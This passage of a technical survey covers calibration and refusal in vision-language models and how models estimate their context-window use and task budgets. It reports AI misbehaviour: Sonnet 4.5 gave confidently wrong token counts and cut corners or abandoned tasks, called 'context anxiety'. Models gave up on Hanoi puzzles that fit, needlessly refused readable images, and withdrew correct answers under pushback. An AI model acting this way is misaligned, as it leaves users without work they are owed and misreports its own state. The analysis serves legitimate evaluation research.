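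They drew a red box around one object and asked what it was, with four options. Then they asked again with a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and a third time with "I don't know" instead. Five small models took the test, with 2 to 5 billion parameters. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B, where guessing would score 25%:

| Visibility | Right answers, no refusal option | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
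|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

To compare the columns, Fauzan and Surya looked for the visibility at which each had moved halfway from its clear-photo value to its limit (chance for accuracy and confidence, 100% for refusals). The gap between accuracy and any other signal is

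W = log₁₀(halfway visibility for accuracy / halfway visibility for the signal)

A positive W means that the signal reacts too late. Accuracy had fallen halfway by the time the distance had shrunk to 12.4 metres. Refusals with the "too unclear" option had risen halfway slightly earlier, at about 14 metres (W = −0.06), but refusals with "I don't know" did so only at about 8 metres (W = 0.18). Neither kind of confidence had fallen halfway even at 1.95 metres, less than a sixth of the distance for accuracy. The ratios between these distances hold even if the estimated distances are all too long or too short by the same factor.

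Three of the other models were also confident on clear photos, and their answer probabilities stayed high in the thickest fog, at 68% to 84%. All three refused at about the right visibility when the refusal option said the image was unclear. They did nearly as well when it said "I don't know", so the wording had a large effect only on Qwen3-VL-2B. The fifth model, SmolVLM2, chose "too unclear" for 96% of the photos without fog, although it could identify 85% of the objects.

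Changing the question had more effect than changing the refusal option. When asked whether the object was, for example, a car, the four confident models almost always answered "No" in the thickest fog and refused at most 1% of the time. So if the technician asks "Is the last digit a 7?", a confident "No" may mean only that the model can't see a 7. It would be safer to ask what the digit is and offer "too blurred to read" as an answer.

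Telling the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear did not help. With this instruction, Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence at 1.95 metres was 96%, higher than without it.

Larger models might do better, and real fog is less uniform than simulated fog. The researchers also shrank each photo to at most 448 by 448 pixels and did not test people, so nobody knows at what visibility a person would have given up. Still, the test covers a range that the usual robustness benchmarks miss. Their five standard fog levels correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, where these models lose almost no accuracy.

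### When the answer probability gives a warning

A model shown a slightly degraded photo still gets most things right, and a useful confidence signal would identify the few it gets wrong. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested this with 100 food photos, each with four possible names. He degraded each photo in six ways at three strengths, then gave the clean and degraded versions to two models with about 2 billion parameters each, for a total of 3,800 answers.

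He measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the conditions in which Qwen2-VL-2B made at least seven mistakes and for which the paper lists both values.

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
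| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Shrunk to 15% and enlarged again | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model's stated confidence averaged 87% to 90% in every condition, so it was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. The answer probability was much better at this, except in severe low light, where accuracy fell by 77 percentage points compared with the clean photos but the answer probability fell by only 6.

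Some of the paper's other figures are weaker evidence than they look. The model was 99% accurate on clean photos, so the AUROC of 0.92 for its answer probability is based on a single mistake. The other model, SmolVLM, showed the same pattern less clearly and gave a usable confidence number in only one of five trial attempts. Neither model had the option to refuse.

Fauzan and Surya found a similar limit. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC of the answer probability fell from 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 metres to 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. On a plain grey image, the model's average answer probability was 82%, about the same as in the thickest fog. That 82% probably reflects how the model picks among options when it sees nothing useful. Both papers suggest using separate software to check image quality before the model runs.

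### Unanswerable videos

A sharp image can also lack the detail that matters, as when a hand covers half the type plate. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests such cases with simulated videos, such as balls falling through pegs. In 702 pairs, one video shows the outcome and the other hides it behind a wall or stops before it can be predicted. Another 702 pairs use the same complete video twice but make the second question unanswerable, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that isn't in the video.

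Sixteen models answered in their own words. A panel of three models, one of them also among the sixteen, judged whether each answer was a refusal. The score is

score = accuracy × (refusals when unanswerable − refusals when answerable)

with negative values counted as zero. The models first got an ordinary prompt, then one that told them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Refused unanswerable, ordinary → instructed | Refused answerable, ordinary → instructed | Score, ordinary → instructed |
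|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.29 → 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.20 → 0.56 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.13 → 0.45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% → 34% | 0.1% → 0.9% | 0.02 → 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.16 → 0.22 |

For most models, the instruction led to many more correct refusals and few needless ones, so they must have been able to recognise many of the unanswerable cases that they had answered under the ordinary prompt. Gemma mostly became more likely to refuse, whether or not the case was answerable.

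Models caught problems in the question more easily than gaps in the video. On the unpredictable scenes, GPT-5 Pro with the ordinary prompt refused 24% of the impossible questions, but only 0.4% of the questions about videos that stopped too early.

The researchers also trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable cases. They trained each probe on one kind of case and tested it on another, and the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. The results were similar when they used only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway. They reported the best-scoring layer for each test, so the figures are somewhat too high.

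To check whether the model uses this information, they added the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable cases to the model's activations. With the instruction to admit ignorance, this raised refusals on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. With the ordinary prompt, refusals rose only from 0% to 1%, as though something in that prompt kept the model from refusing. This difference between prompts is not general, since the same change in LLaVA-Video-7B raised refusals to about 50% with either prompt.

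Pramono and colleagues conclude that models encode the need to refuse but fail to express it. The evidence supports this for the three small open models whose activations they examined. For Gemini and GPT-5, the only evidence is the effect of the instruction.

### Not seeing a detail and not knowing a fact

Suppose the model can read "IP55" on the plate but doesn't know that it describes protection against dust and water. The manual would help the technician here, but a better photo wouldn't. The technician needs a better photo if the final digit is too blurred to read.

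Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, studied gaps in knowledge separately from poor image quality by using only clear images and questions that required outside facts. They asked the model each question ten times and counted the fact as known if at least seven answers were right. Before any further training, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered that it did not know on 1.8% of all questions, although it lacked the knowledge for 40%.

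Models trained to admit ignorance in such cases also began to do so for blurred photos. That is useful, but they had learned a standard refusal such as "I don't know", which doesn't tell the technician whether to take another photo or look in the manual.

Confidence may also be less reliable on questions about what is visible than on questions that need outside knowledge. In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) reduced a model's confidence to yes or no and counted how often it matched whether the answer was right. When they set a threshold on answer probability, Qwen2.5-VL's confidence matched 79% of the time on the knowledge questions and 60% on the visual ones. Its stated confidence matched 76% and 58% of the time. The gap partly reflects how often the model was wrong, since a model that always reported low confidence would score well on a test where most of its answers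 were wrong.

### Needless refusals

A model that refused to read any plate would look perfect if it were tested only on unreadable photos. The table gives the *TRAPSBench* scores of five invented models, each tested on both readable and unreadable plates.

| Model | Read correctly (readable) | Refused (readable) | Refused (unreadable) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
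| Always refuses | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 45% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Too cautious | 60% | 35% | 95% | 0.36 |
| Selective | 85% | 5% | 70% | 0.55 |

The too-cautious model catches more unreadable plates than the selective one, but it also rejects a third of the good photos. *Dr. No* (2026) reports a stricter measure, dual accuracy, which gives credit only if a model answers a solvable question correctly and declines to answer the unsolvable version of it.

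Real models also make the error of rejecting images they can read. At a visibility of 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly for 74% of the objects when it had to choose, but picked "too unclear" for 64% when that option was available. These figures add up to 138%, so at least 38% of the objects were ones it got right when it had to choose but rejected when it could. Lucky guesses could explain only about 9 of those 38 percentage points.

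In an extreme case, LLaVA-1.5 withdrew all its answers when Ding and colleagues replied "I don't think your answer is right". Its score for judging its own answers to the knowledge questions then rose from 25% to 90%, simply because about 90% of the answers were wrong.

Training can also make models too cautious. With Song and colleagues' simplest method, the share of questions on which LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly admitted ignorance rose from 1.8% to 32.7%, but the share it answered correctly fell from 45.8% to 34.4%. Another method, which also trained the model to prefer a correct answer over a refusal when it knew the fact, kept correct answers at 45.9% but raised correct admissions only to 14.1%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes this trade-off as inherent in the task.

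A model can abstain without losing many correct answers, though. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the scores the model gives to possible first tokens. The classifier replaces doubtful answers with "none of the above". It caught 74% of unanswerable questions and lost 8 correct answers, while a rival method caught 65% and lost 62. These were multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold when the model has to write out a serial number.

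### Asking for a closer look

If the software has shrunk a sharp photo, the model could request a larger version instead of refusing to read it. Several systems allow this, and their developers have begun to check whether models make these requests at the right times.

Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *$R^2$*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B a tool that zooms in on part of an image. They ran it with and without the tool on seven benchmarks and sorted the questions by whether zooming helped. Three of their five groups show the problem:

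| Question | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Zooms per question | Zooms after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zooming unnecessary | 98% | 95% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Zooming helps | 12% | 83% | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Zooming harms | 89% | 36% | 2.24 | 1.01 |

The differences in accuracy are partly a result of how the researchers sorted the questions, which was by this model's own results. But the model zoomed about once per question even when it didn't need to, and it zoomed most often on questions where zooming did harm. Questions where zooming helped made up at most 12% of any benchmark.

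Zhao and colleagues then trained the model to avoid zooms that contributed little. Accuracy rose to 61% on the questions where zooming had done harm, but the model now zoomed about once per question, whatever the type. They acknowledge that this does not show the model can decide whether to zoom at all.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested whether models use the enlarged area a zoom tool returns by swapping it for a random area of the same image. On a benchmark about small details, Qwen3-VL-8B used the zoom tool well in 21% of its runs. In another 71%, it either strongly favoured the right answer before zooming or gained almost nothing from the enlarged area. Mini-o3, a model trained to search images in several steps, used the tool well in 45% of its runs.

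The models in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) used the zoom tool in at least 99% of cases where they did not need it. Penalising every zoom is too crude a solution, because a small constant penalty made one of the models stop using the tool entirely.

Models that start from a small image seem to make more sensible requests for a larger one. Yang and colleagues' VisionThink model requested the full image more often on benchmarks about charts and reading text than on most others. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, it answered at least 70% of questions from the small version. These are averages for whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether the model requested the full version of the particular images that needed it.

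Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, trained a similar system, AwaRes, to view a small image and request sharper crops of only the parts it needs. After the first stage of training, it requested crops even when the small image was enough. They then penalised both needless and missed requests, with a larger penalty for missed ones. The final system scored 80.3% across six benchmarks, compared with 80.5% for a model that always received the full image, and used 36% as many visual tokens. It must have requested detail in many cases that needed it, though the small image was probably enough for many of the questions.

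## Estimating how much of the context window is used

Each crop a model requests and each page it opens adds tokens to its context. An agent that checks the technician's photo, searches the manual and writes a report may add to its context dozens of times. To plan the rest of its work, it needs to know how many tokens it has used and how many remain. Anthropic's server supplies these figures to two Claude models. Other models have to estimate them, unless the developer's software counts the tokens for them.

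### The count in Claude's input

In every request to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the API adds a line to the system prompt giving the total token budget, which is 200000 because both models have a context window of that size. After each tool call, the API adds another line, such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". According to Anthropic, developers don't add these lines themselves.

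Image tokens count towards the total. Suppose the agent now opens the technician's photo, which uses 1,564 tokens on these models, and the tool call and its text use another 436. The next update would be based on

used = 35,000 + 1,564 + 436 = 37,000

remaining = 200,000 − 37,000 = 163,000

The model doesn't need to do this subtraction, because the line already contains the answer. The figures reach the model as text, not through an internal gauge, though Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as having "built-in context awareness". Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, in a version from October 2025, explains that Claude was trained to use the figures to keep working until the end of a task. It compares a model without them to a cooking-show contestant without a clock.

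The usage figures Sonnet 4.5 receives are exact only when they arrive. If it then writes a 10,000-token report without calling a tool, it gets no update while writing and has to estimate how many tokens it has added. In a conversation without tools, it gets the context window's total size but no usage figures.

Usage can also go down, because on both models the server removes the reasoning from earlier turns. If a conversation has reached 60,000 tokens, including 20,000 tokens of old reasoning, and the new turn adds 5,000, the context holds 60,000 − 20,000 + 5,000 = 45,000 tokens. Adding up everything the model has read and written would give 65,000.

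Anthropic's pages conflict on which models have this feature. In December 2025, *What's new in Claude 4.5* listed six, including Opus 4.5. The current documentation states that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the lines.

### Cognition and "context anxiety"

The best-known report of a model misjudging its remaining space comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It concerns Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models that are supposed to receive exact figures. According to *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025), Cognition tested the model for a few days before its release. Devin's scores on the company's full-task tests rose by 12%, but the model behaved so differently from earlier ones that Cognition had to redesign the agent. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) gives two reasons for the redesign: the model summarised its work aggressively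 near the end of its window, and it wrote its thoughts and observations into files.

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, quotes Cognition's more detailed blog post. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and was "very precise about these wrong estimates". Nolan doesn't give the size of the errors, but to use invented numbers, a model that had used 120,000 of its 200,000 tokens might have put the remainder at 52,340 instead of 80,000. Such an exact figure looks like a reading from a counter, so a user would have little reason to doubt it.

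As the supposed limit approached, the model made decisions faster and sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished, even though it had plenty of space left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". Anthropic had intended the opposite effect. *What's new in Claude 4.5* describes the usage updates as a way to help prevent the model from abandoning tasks too early.

Cognition worked around this by switching on the 1-million-token window, then a beta feature, but having its own software stop at 200,000 tokens. After that, the model behaved normally and no longer took shortcuts.

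The wrong estimates are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's documentation, which says that the model receives the exact number of tokens remaining after every tool call. A coding agent calls tools constantly, so the model could simply copy the latest figure. The obvious explanation is that the figures never reached the model inside Devin, but Marcu, Kellogg and Nolan don't mention them. Anthropic's announcement says that Sonnet 4.5 tracks its available tokens but doesn't explain how, and the documentation that describes the figures dates from about four weeks after Cognition's test.

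The workaround may have worked by changing the total stated in the system prompt. According to the October documentation, that total was 1 million tokens for customers using the larger window. If Devin's requests included it, a model that had used 150,000 tokens would have appeared to have 850,000 left instead of 50,000, so it would have had no reason to hurry. If they didn't, it is unclear how the model could have detected the change, because developers turn on the larger window with a setting outside the prompt text.

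So the model probably did receive the total. If it had also received the usage updates, its estimates should have been right. Sonnet 4.5 may have received the total but no updates, and overestimated how much it had used, which would explain both observations. But it might also have received the updates and not used them. The published accounts don't give enough detail to tell which happened.

If the total explains why the workaround helped, the model worked better because it had a misleading figure. It could have answered 850,000 tokens if asked how much space was left, even though Cognition's software would have stopped it after another 50,000.

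### Guessing without a count

Most models receive no usage figures from the server, so a direct test of their estimates is more informative than Cognition's experience. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this kind. The paper's system stores a model's context as a file that the model can edit, for instance to delete old search results. The model has to know how full the context is to edit it in time.

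The researchers gave three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the same 50 inputs of different lengths and asked how many tokens the context contained. They compared each answer with the length reported by the model's provider, because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

On longer inputs, the models kept giving the same guesses, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens. If they had been counting, their answers would have varied with input length. Shao and colleagues suspect that the numbers reflect token counts the models saw in training. That could also explain why Sonnet 4.5 gave such precise but wrong figures at Cognition, though nobody has tested this.

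GPT-5.4's estimates were the closest to the real lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, which would lead a model to overestimate how much space remains. For example, if a 32,000-token window holds 30,000 tokens and the model guesses 20,000, it would plan as if it had 12,000 tokens left instead of 2,000. Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite error at Cognition, so users can't correct for the bias by assuming that all models, or even all Claude models, err in the same direction.

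The researchers then inserted a hint a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the input, giving the token count at that point. Hints made the estimates more accurate, and later hints helped more.

Some of this improvement arises because a later hint leaves the model less text to estimate. With a hint three-quarters of the way through a 10,000-token input, the model has to estimate only the last 2,500 tokens. If it misjudges that part by 30%, its total is off by 750 tokens, or 7.5%. With a hint a quarter of the way through, the same 30% error applies to 7,500 tokens and puts the total off by 2,250, or 22.5%. The advantage of a later hint therefore doesn't show that the model became any better at judging length. Either way, a recent count is more useful to the technician than an old one.

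In their main experiments, Shao and colleagues used software to count tokens instead of relying on the models' estimates. The software sent a reminder when 2,048 tokens remained, which is at 29,952 tokens for a limit of 32,000. On a set of command-line tasks, the context of the small model Qwen3.5-9B typically peaked at 30,200 tokens, just past that point, and the model never edited its context in half of the tasks. The larger Qwen3.6-27B made more edits, and its context typically peaked at 17,600 tokens. It seems to have cleared space without waiting for the reminder, but it could have done so because old material was no longer useful, without estimating the token count.

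### Why the count is not available from inside

A model can't give the number of tokens in its input, even though its calculations use each token's position to follow word order. Those positions aren't written in the text as numbers the model can copy, and the text includes no running total unless software adds one.

The text also doesn't show where one token ends and the next begins. "Warranty" might be one token and "IP55" three. The model receives each token as a number from a fixed list and has to learn from training how many characters each one stands for.

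Models can learn to keep some kinds of running count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of a fixed width. To determine whether the next word fits, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line. In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" makes 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model starts a new line.

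The researchers tested line widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting the breaks in the right places. They found that its activations contained a count of the characters in the line, and that altering this count changed the line breaks. Probes that read the count were typically off by about 5 characters, and the count became less precise as the line got longer. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examines the same kind of internal count in another model and suggests that training could make it clearer.

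This character count restarts at every new line, so it doesn't measure the length of the whole context. Text with fixed-width lines is common in training data, and counting characters helps a model predict where those lines end. Ordinary text rarely depends on how many tokens came before, so models probably gain little from learning that total. Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether the model could state its character count in words.

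Models also hold some information about how long their answers will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations, how many tokens remained in its current answer. On school maths problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. However, the researchers didn't ask the model for its own estimate. The answers were also short, so the result is weak evidence about a context of 100,000 tokens.

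### Counting words

There is more evidence on how well models count words, which at least have visible boundaries. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on small tasks of this kind in English, Chinese and Korean. Its "tokens" are whole English words and single Chinese or Korean characters, not the pieces that a model's software produces.

Three of the tasks involve counting. In the first, models count the words in a text or write a text with an exact number of words, from 5 to 254. In the second, they sort three texts by length. The lengths differ by about 10%, and guessing would be right 17% of the time. In the third, they count how many times one word appears, which is always between 1 and 10.

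| | Exact length | Sorting by length | Occurrences of one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 96% | 89% |
| o3 | 94% | 90% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 78% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 29% | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 25% | 58% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than people at counting how many times a single word appeared, but it got the exact length right only 38% of the time. It was much better at telling which text was longer. A model may therefore be useful for comparing lengths even when its length estimate is wrong.

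Accuracy fell quickly as texts got longer. Averaged over all the models, counts were right more than 60% of the time for texts under 10 words and less than 20% of the time for texts over 75. When asked to write a text of an exact length over 75 words, the models succeeded less than 10% of the time. Only o3 stayed between 80% and 100% at every length.

These scores understate how well the models would judge a context window, because only the exact number counted as right. Answering 99 for a text of 100 words would score zero, but an error of 1% would hardly matter to an agent planning its work. *TASE* doesn't report how far off the wrong answers were. The models it tested are from 2025 or earlier.

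Zhao and colleagues blame the way models split text into tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, since o3 also reads tokens and came close to the human score. Training on artificially generated examples also helped, raising the score of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from 5% to 27% on exact length.

Asking models to work step by step also raised their scores, and a model that numbers the words as it goes should be able to count the words in a sentence reliably. But counting a whole context this way would use up more of the context window. Copying out a 35,000-token context would add at least 35,000 tokens, leaving Sonnet 4.5 with at most 130,000 of its remaining 165,000. The model would then have to convert its word count into tokens. OpenAI's average of three-quarters of a word per token could be far off for a parts catalogue full of serial numbers, and photos contain no words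 to count. A tool could return the token count in a short line of text, and Shao and colleagues suggest that future models could use one to check their usage.

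## Judging whether a task fits the remaining budget

To judge whether it can finish a task, an agent that knows exactly how many tokens it has left must still estimate how many the task will use. The technician's agent, for example, might have 163,000 tokens left and every chapter of the manual still to search for warranty terms. It may give up on a job it could finish if its estimate is too high, or run out of tokens halfway through if the estimate is too low.

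### The Tower of Hanoi test

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured context anxiety with a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of n disks, the player must first move the other n − 1 out of the way, and later move them back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has

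moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The models had to write each move on a separate line, which takes about 13 tokens, or about 25 for Claude models, which divide text differently. A full solution then needs roughly

10 disks: 1,023 moves, or 13,300 tokens (25,600 for Claude)

12 disks: 4,095 moves, or 53,200 tokens (102,400 for Claude)

The researchers gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, and got 1,585 usable answers out of 1,620. A judge model searched the reasoning in each answer for remarks that the solution was too long to write out. The researchers attributed a failure to context anxiety if the model gave up and blamed a lack of space, and to a lack of ability if it tried and got the moves wrong.

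| Model | Output limit, in tokens | Solved with 8 disks | Solved with 10 disks | Share of failures attributed to context anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64,000 | 41% | 8% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60,000 | 29% | 5% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | 34% | 7% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | 61% | 22% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 55% | 16% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | 22% | 3% | 5.1% |

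The last column gives percentages of failed puzzles, not of all puzzles. Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed about 32% of the puzzles, so it gave up on about 23% of all puzzles, compared with about 3% for Sonnet 4.5.

The paper states that every puzzle fits within the models' output limits, but at its own figure of 25 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 102,400 tokens, far more than either Claude model can output. Sonnet 3.7 gave up on nearly all of the hardest puzzles. If it had no room for those 30 solutions, nearly half of its roughly 63 decisions to give up were correct. DeepSeek R1 had room for a 12-disk solution, but with fewer than 7,000 tokens left for its reasoning, which normally counts towards the same limit. The figure of 25 tokens per move may be too high, though, because the paper also lists a 2% success rate for Sonnet 4.5 on 12 disks, which would be impossible if a solution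 took that many tokens.

The automatic labels also contain errors. Three people labelled 50 of the answers. By their labels, the judge models wrongly flagged 21.2% of the answers without remarks about length and missed 20.0% of the answers with them. The low shares for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini may therefore all be false alarms rather than context anxiety, but false alarms can't explain the 73.4% for Sonnet 3.7.

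The low share for Sonnet 4.5 is surprising because Cognition first described the problem in this model. Anthropic also saw Sonnet 4.5 wrap up its work early in long coding sessions, even when the software summarised the earlier conversation to free space. Its engineers had to clear the context completely and start a new agent with handover notes. When they ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness (the software around a model that runs its tools and manages its context), "the behavior was gone", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. Sonnet 4.5 may stop early when its context window fills up, but not when the answer is long. A Hanoi puzzle is a single short request, so the model had almost its whole window free.

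### What the remarks cost

Answers with remarks about length were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be right, after the researchers adjusted for the model and the number of disks. Some gap was inevitable because a solution that stops halfway is wrong. The figure doesn't show that the models would have solved the puzzles if they had kept going.

Right answers with such remarks were 2,323 tokens (54%) longer than right answers without them. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that worrying about space makes models less efficient. But in a second experiment, where models had to find the shortest path through a grid, right answers with such remarks were shorter than those without. The longest path in the grid experiment was 24 moves, and the prompt asked only for a list of directions, so any remark that the answer was too long to write out was clearly wrong.

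### Did overestimates lead the models to give up?

Igbinedion and colleagues blame context anxiety on bad estimates. After each answer, they asked the same model how many tokens its solution had taken, and calculated

token ratio = estimated tokens / actual tokens

Answers that remarked on length had an overestimate of about 24%, while the rest had an underestimate of about 19%. The researchers think a model gives up before making a real attempt because it expects the puzzle to take too many tokens.

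This is hard to establish because each model gave its estimate after it had finished, with its solution in the prompt. It was therefore judging the length of an existing text, not predicting how many tokens a task would take. Giving up could raise the ratio by itself, because a shortened solution contains fewer tokens. Suppose a model always estimates 1,000 tokens, whatever the length of its solution. The ratio would be 1,000 / 806 = 1.24 if it gave up after 806 tokens, and 1,000 / 1,235 = 0.81 if it wrote a full solution of 1,235 tokens. The ratios in this invented example match both results, even though the estimate had no influence on the decision to stop.

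Real models have behaved similarly. Shao and colleagues saw models repeat the same few guesses for contexts of different lengths. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed three small models their own summaries and found that the models misjudged the length of longer summaries more.

One result points the other way, since wrong answers with remarks about length used more tokens than wrong answers without them. That would lower their ratio if the actual token count included reasoning. The estimate excluded reasoning, but the paper doesn't say whether the actual count did. The comparison of ratios also doesn't appear to adjust for the model, so a tendency to overestimate in Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 could explain part of the difference.

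In a better test, the researchers would ask for the estimate before the models start work. They could then tell some models the true length of a solution and see whether those models gave up less often.

### Training on solutions without the remarks

Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to reduce context anxiety by fine-tuning OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that led to correct solutions and contained no remarks about length. They trained the model on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers.

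| Disks | Rate of remarks about length, before → after | Solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 3.3% → 6.7% |

If there were 30 test puzzles of each size, as in the main experiment, the model solved two more 5-disk puzzles and one more 7-disk puzzle. A 7-disk solution takes only about 1,650 tokens, so the remarks about length were unfounded. But the model still failed nearly every time when those remarks became much rarer, which suggests that it mostly lacked the ability to solve the puzzles.

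The training could also have taught the model to leave out the remarks without changing how soon it gave up. The trained model's wrong attempts ran to as many as 38,000 tokens, which is some evidence against this. The choice of examples also mattered, since a version trained on all correct solutions, including those with remarks, solved only 46.7% of the 5-disk puzzles. But on the smallest grids, that version improved from 3.3% to 23.3%, while the filtered version reached 30.0%, so most of the gain there didn't depend on removing the remarks.

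### Agents that expect the work to be cheap

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight models predicted how many tokens they would need for each of 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench. They could inspect the code first, but not attempt a fix. All eight usually underestimated, especially for input tokens, which can run into the millions as an agent rereads its growing context. The correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39 at best. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to make the prediction as to do the task.

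An agent might judge better once it has started. To test this, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded five models working without a budget limit in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to a given turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. For runs that succeeded, a range that contained the true remaining cost scored

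score = 1 − width of the range / true remaining cost

with negative values counted as zero. If 1,000 tokens remained, a range of 900 to 1,200 would score 0.7. A range of 500 to 900 would score nothing, because it misses the true cost.

In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models' estimated ranges were too low more often than too high. The best hit rate was 50%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse setting. Since the prompt included the usage so far, the models must have misjudged the remaining work. After using 60% of the budget on runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time.

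The warnings were useful when models gave them. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting whether it would solve the box-pushing puzzle within budget from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, though, the ranges it predicted for how much of the budget it would need missed the actual amount more than half the time.

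These results are compatible with those of the Hanoi study. The Hanoi answers with remarks about length had overestimates, but the rest had underestimates, as in *BAGEN*. The tasks also differ in how easily a model can predict their length. It can calculate that 12 disks take 4,095 moves, and so predict a long answer before it starts, but the length of a bug fix depends on failed tests and wrong turns that it may not predict.

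An agent has to estimate both the work left and the space left, and it can get both wrong at once. Suppose a task will take 60,000 more tokens and 80,000 remain. If the agent thinks the task will take 40,000 and only 30,000 remain, it will give up on a task that fits, even though it has underestimated the work. Cognition reported a similar error in estimating the remaining tokens.

### Does stating the budget help?

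Telling a model its budget would be the obvious remedy if the main problem were a wrong belief about that budget. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using 136 small program repairs and Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model. In the conditions with a limit, software stopped each run at 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

| Condition | Repaired |
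|---|---|
| No limit mentioned, and none below 40,000 tokens | 73.5% |
| Limit stated but not enforced | 76.5% |
| Limit enforced but not mentioned | 53.5% |
| Limit enforced, with an unrelated sentence in the prompt | 60.7% |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% |

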